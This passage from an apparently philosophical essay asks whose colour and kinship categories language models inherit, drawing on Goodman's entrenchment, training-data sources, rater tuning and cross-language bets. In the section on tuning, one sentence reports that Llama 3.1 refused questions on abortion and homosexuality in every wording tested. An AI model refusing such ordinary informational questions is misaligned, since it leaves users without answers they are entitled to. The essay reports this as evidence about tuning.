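"English speakers" may be too broad a description of the people who wrote the English text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Wikipedia, eBay, blogs and a site for fans of films and games among Common Crawl's most frequent sources, and notes that the archive leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, leans heavily toward Wikipedia,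 patents and American news.

Niedermann and colleagues raised the possibility that a model would name colors as painters or designers do. GPT-4's surplus of color words gives this some support. Its trouble with CIELAB coordinates also suggests that it learned partly from pages that list color names beside their codes.

A table that pairs "olive" with a color code shows where the word applies, but its writer isn't predicting anything about olive things. In Goodman's terms, the writer has used the word without projecting it. Projections are more likely to appear in recipes, repair manuals and gardening advice, where someone might write that yellow leaves mean too much water. So a model may learn a category's boundaries from one group of people and what to expect of its members from another.

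Some training text comes from people only indirectly, through other AI models. Wilson and colleagues report that AI models generated around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The earlier models' categories could affect the later one, as in a chain of learners.

### The people who tune the model

After the main training, people write sample answers for the model to imitate and rate the answers it gives. Their work affects everything the model says afterwards, and it can override what the model learned from the main training text. Llama 3.1 declined to answer questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings that Nguyen and Ahmad tried, and it almost certainly didn't learn to do that from the web. Olmo 2 became much better at naming colors just as its training moved on to text that included instructions.

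If these workers passed on their own outlook, models should resemble the places where the workers live. Wilson and colleagues, who surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, describe the country as a leading center for this kind of work. Yet GPT's survey answers are closest to those of rich Western countries, and in *When AI Speaks* the models' excess of individualism was greatest for Nigeria, at more than twice the average. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Nigerian result may not hold for Kenya and companies hire raters in many countries. Raters also usually follow the developer's guidelines, so they may pass on the developer's outlook instead of their own.

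Probably no such guideline covers where green ends and blue begins. Tuning probably affects which of its existing categories a model uses by default, such as whether it calls a chip "blue" or "navy", more than it gives the model new ones.

### No existing community

In *Which Humans?*, GPT's survey answers were closer to those of Western nations than to others, but still unlike any nation's. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier among the human populations on the third and fourth. They add that efforts to make models harmless may make them less like people in general. The color vocabularies that Gemini developed from invented words were close to those of several unwritten languages it can't have learned, perhaps because the model is biased toward efficient categories.

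Perhaps a model's categories belong to no existing community because they blend those of many. The model might put a boundary somewhere between those of two languages, where nobody puts it. Or it might switch between the two languages' boundaries, in which case its categories would belong to different communities at different times.

This hypothesis is weak in that almost any mismatch with people would seem to fit it. GPT-4's overuse of *goluboy*, for example, could come from blending Russian with English or from training on too little Russian. To distinguish these explanations, the hypothesis would have to predict where the boundary should fall, for example that it moves toward the English division as the share of English text rises. Researchers could test that by training small models on different mixtures of the two languages.

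### Speakers who leave no text

All five candidates leave out most of the world's languages. The multilingual collection mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers and a long written tradition, yet its share of mC4 would fill only a few novels. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to have their writing where AI companies can easily get it. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages for help. But many languages are unwritten, so they have no pages to collect.

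Goodman's entrenchment depends on which categories people have projected, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A Berinmo speaker who has learned which leaves are good to eat has projected Berinmo categories many times. A model could learn the boundaries of those categories from linguists' descriptions, but its training data would contain almost no examples of people reasoning with them.

Entrenchment belongs to classes, not words, so text in one language can help entrench a category used in another. Tahitian *ninamu* and Vietnamese *xanh* both cover green and blue. If they cover the same range, every projection a Vietnamese writer makes with *xanh* also adds to the record of the Tahitian category. Speakers of a language with little written text may therefore be better represented than the amount of that text would suggest, if a widely written language divides colors the same way. The Berinmo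 word centered near yellow has no obvious counterpart in a widely written language.

### Entrenchment with several histories

What should Goodman's rule tell a learner who has read the records of many communities? Suppose that in every family studied so far, the owner's younger brother inherited the house. An English speaker might conclude that brothers inherit. A Javanese speaker, whose word for a younger sibling covers both sexes, might conclude that younger siblings do. If the next owner has an older brother and a younger sister, the first generalization predicts that the brother will inherit, and the second predicts that the sister will.

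On one reading, entrenchment is relative to a language. "Brother" is better entrenched in English and the sibling word in Javanese, so a model should expect the older brother to inherit when the question is in English and the younger sister when it is in Javanese. This reading is closest to Goodman's, since Dorst takes him to have meant the record of one's own linguistic community. It works well enough when each person belongs to one community. But a model answers in both languages, and its two answers about the same house can't both be right.

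A model with different expectations in different languages could be made to lose money on bets. In the earlier example of the three dark blue tiles, someone who starts with Russian habits gives a light blue tile a 13% chance of being faulty, and someone with English habits gives it 74%. Suppose a model gives 13% in Russian and 74% in English, and accepts any bet that is fair by the probability it gives in that language. Anyone could buy a ticket from it in Russian for 13 cents that pays a dollar if the tile is faulty, then sell the ticket back to it in English for 74 cents. The model would lose 61 cents whether or not the tile is faulty.

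For inheritance, a defender of indexing could reply that the right category is the one the family's own society uses, since its customs determine who gets the house. That seems correct, but it ties the category to the place and not to the language of the question, since someone can ask about Java in English.

Alternatively, one could pool the projections of all communities. If people project equally often per token of text, the record for "brother" in mC4 is 4.5 million times as long as the record for the Javanese word, and Goodman's rule easily favors the English generalization. But the rule concerns what people have projected, not what they have published, and counting speakers instead of pages could change the verdict. English has about 7.5 times as many pages as Chinese in Common Crawl but only about 1.3 times as many speakers. A 7.5-fold difference might make a predicate "much better"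 entrenched, as the rule requires, but a 1.3-fold difference surely would not.

Pooling would also invalidate a small community's inductions whenever a larger group had a long record with an overlapping category, however well the small community's own category had served it. Since Goodman justifies induction by accepted practice, it is hard to see why another community's practice should override its own.

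Finally, entrenchment might be undefined for such a learner. On a strong version of this view, only those who take part in a practice inherit its record, so a model that has merely read about several practices has none. It would then have no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", which is hard to accept when every community it has read about projects "green" or something compatible with it, and none projects "grue". On a weaker version, entrenchment gives no answer only when two conflicting categories each have a long record somewhere. This seems the best reading because it keeps Goodman's preference for "green" over "grue". His rule already doesn't choose between equally entrenched predicates, and this reading extends that to records that belong to different people.

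Learning from text also affects what evidence a model gets. Dorst notes that evidence, for Goodman, consists of statements, so "this emerald is green" and "this emerald is grue" are different pieces of evidence about one stone. This distinction matters more for a model that learns from reports than for a person looking at the stone. An English writer can report that three blue tiles cracked without mentioning that they were dark, while a Russian writer would normally have to choose between *siniy* and *goluboy*. No rule for weighing the two reports could recover the missing shade from the English one.

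### Can both classifications be right?

A pluralist would say that there was never a single right set of categories for the model to have. The philosopher John Dupré argues for promiscuous realism, the view that the world contains many real similarities and that people with different purposes pick out different ones. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, for example, while cooks and florists have good reasons to group them separately from lilies. Both groupings are legitimate and more than a matter of words, because each is based on real features that the plants share.

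Goodman's pluralism goes further than Dupré's. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he denies that there is a ready-made world to which the many right accounts must correspond. He thinks no induction would be valid or invalid without kinds selected through an evolving tradition. Unlike Dupré's cook and botanist, who can appeal to the onion, Goodman's two communities can appeal only to their traditions and to how well their inductions and categories fit together.

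Either view makes sense of a model that sorts blues differently for a Russian and an American. Both views help less with who inherits the house. There may be nothing wrong with the English word "brother" or its Javanese counterpart, but only one person will inherit. Two classifications can describe the past equally well and still lead people to conflicting expectations, at least one of which will be wrong.

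### Should success in prediction decide?

A realist would judge the category by that disappointment. On this view, a category deserves projection if it keeps giving true predictions, which it does when it matches the causes that make things alike. Usage is at most a sign of this. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended a view of this kind, and it fits Quine's remark that scientific standards eventually take over from inborn ones. A model should therefore choose between words for the fruit by examining more fruit, not by checking whose word has the longer record.

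This seems right when there is more fruit to check, but the rule has to work before then. Goodman's problem arises when both generalizations fit everything observed so far. English and Berinmo categories have each served their speakers for a long time, so past success in general does not favor either. Success within one subject might, if "green" had predicted ripeness better than the Berinmo word. But somebody would have to compare the two records, and which predictions count depends on what people want to know. The realist's own test therefore also depends on the purposes Dupré describes.

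A language model learns to predict the next word. During training, it does better when it expects Russian writers to use *siniy* where they do, whether or not dark blue things have anything else in common. If the same berries appear in Russian and English text, the model does best by following each language's categories in that language. Realists might expect a model trained on prediction to do well by their standard, but predicting text favors something like indexed entrenchment, even if predicting what the berries are like would favor a single set of categories.

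### Learning a category from a few examples

Someone might object that it matters little which community's categories a model starts with, because the user can teach it the right ones. Models learn quickly from examples in a prompt, as they did with invented color words, and enough examples can also change how they generalize.

Correcting the model in the prompt works well for a user who knows which category is wrong. For example, one light blue tile that isn't faulty is enough to show that the fault doesn't affect all blue tiles. This is also the most practical remedy for unwritten languages, since a list of 330 color chips with speakers' words for them fits easily into a prompt.

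But prior categories have the most influence when a learner has only a few examples. With the numbers from the tile example, a learner that starts out giving *siniy* a 5% chance needs to see five faulty dark blue tiles before it thinks the fault is more likely to affect only dark blue tiles than all blue ones. A learner that starts at 50% favors the narrower category after one. Two models with different priors could therefore learn different things from the same few examples.

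Learning in this way also has limits, since models that coped with six invented color words struggled with 14. A model also normally loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends. Naming a community in the prompt is quicker than giving examples, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes such prompts as only partially effective for values. They can work only if the model already knows something about the community.

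Above all, users have to notice that there is something to teach. Someone who has eaten three dark blue berries and asks whether a light blue one is safe is unlikely to mention that some languages treat the two colors as different, so the model will answer using the categories it already has. A Berinmo speaker who supplied a full list of color names would correct the model's naming, but the model would still lack what Berinmo speakers have learned about the things those names cover.
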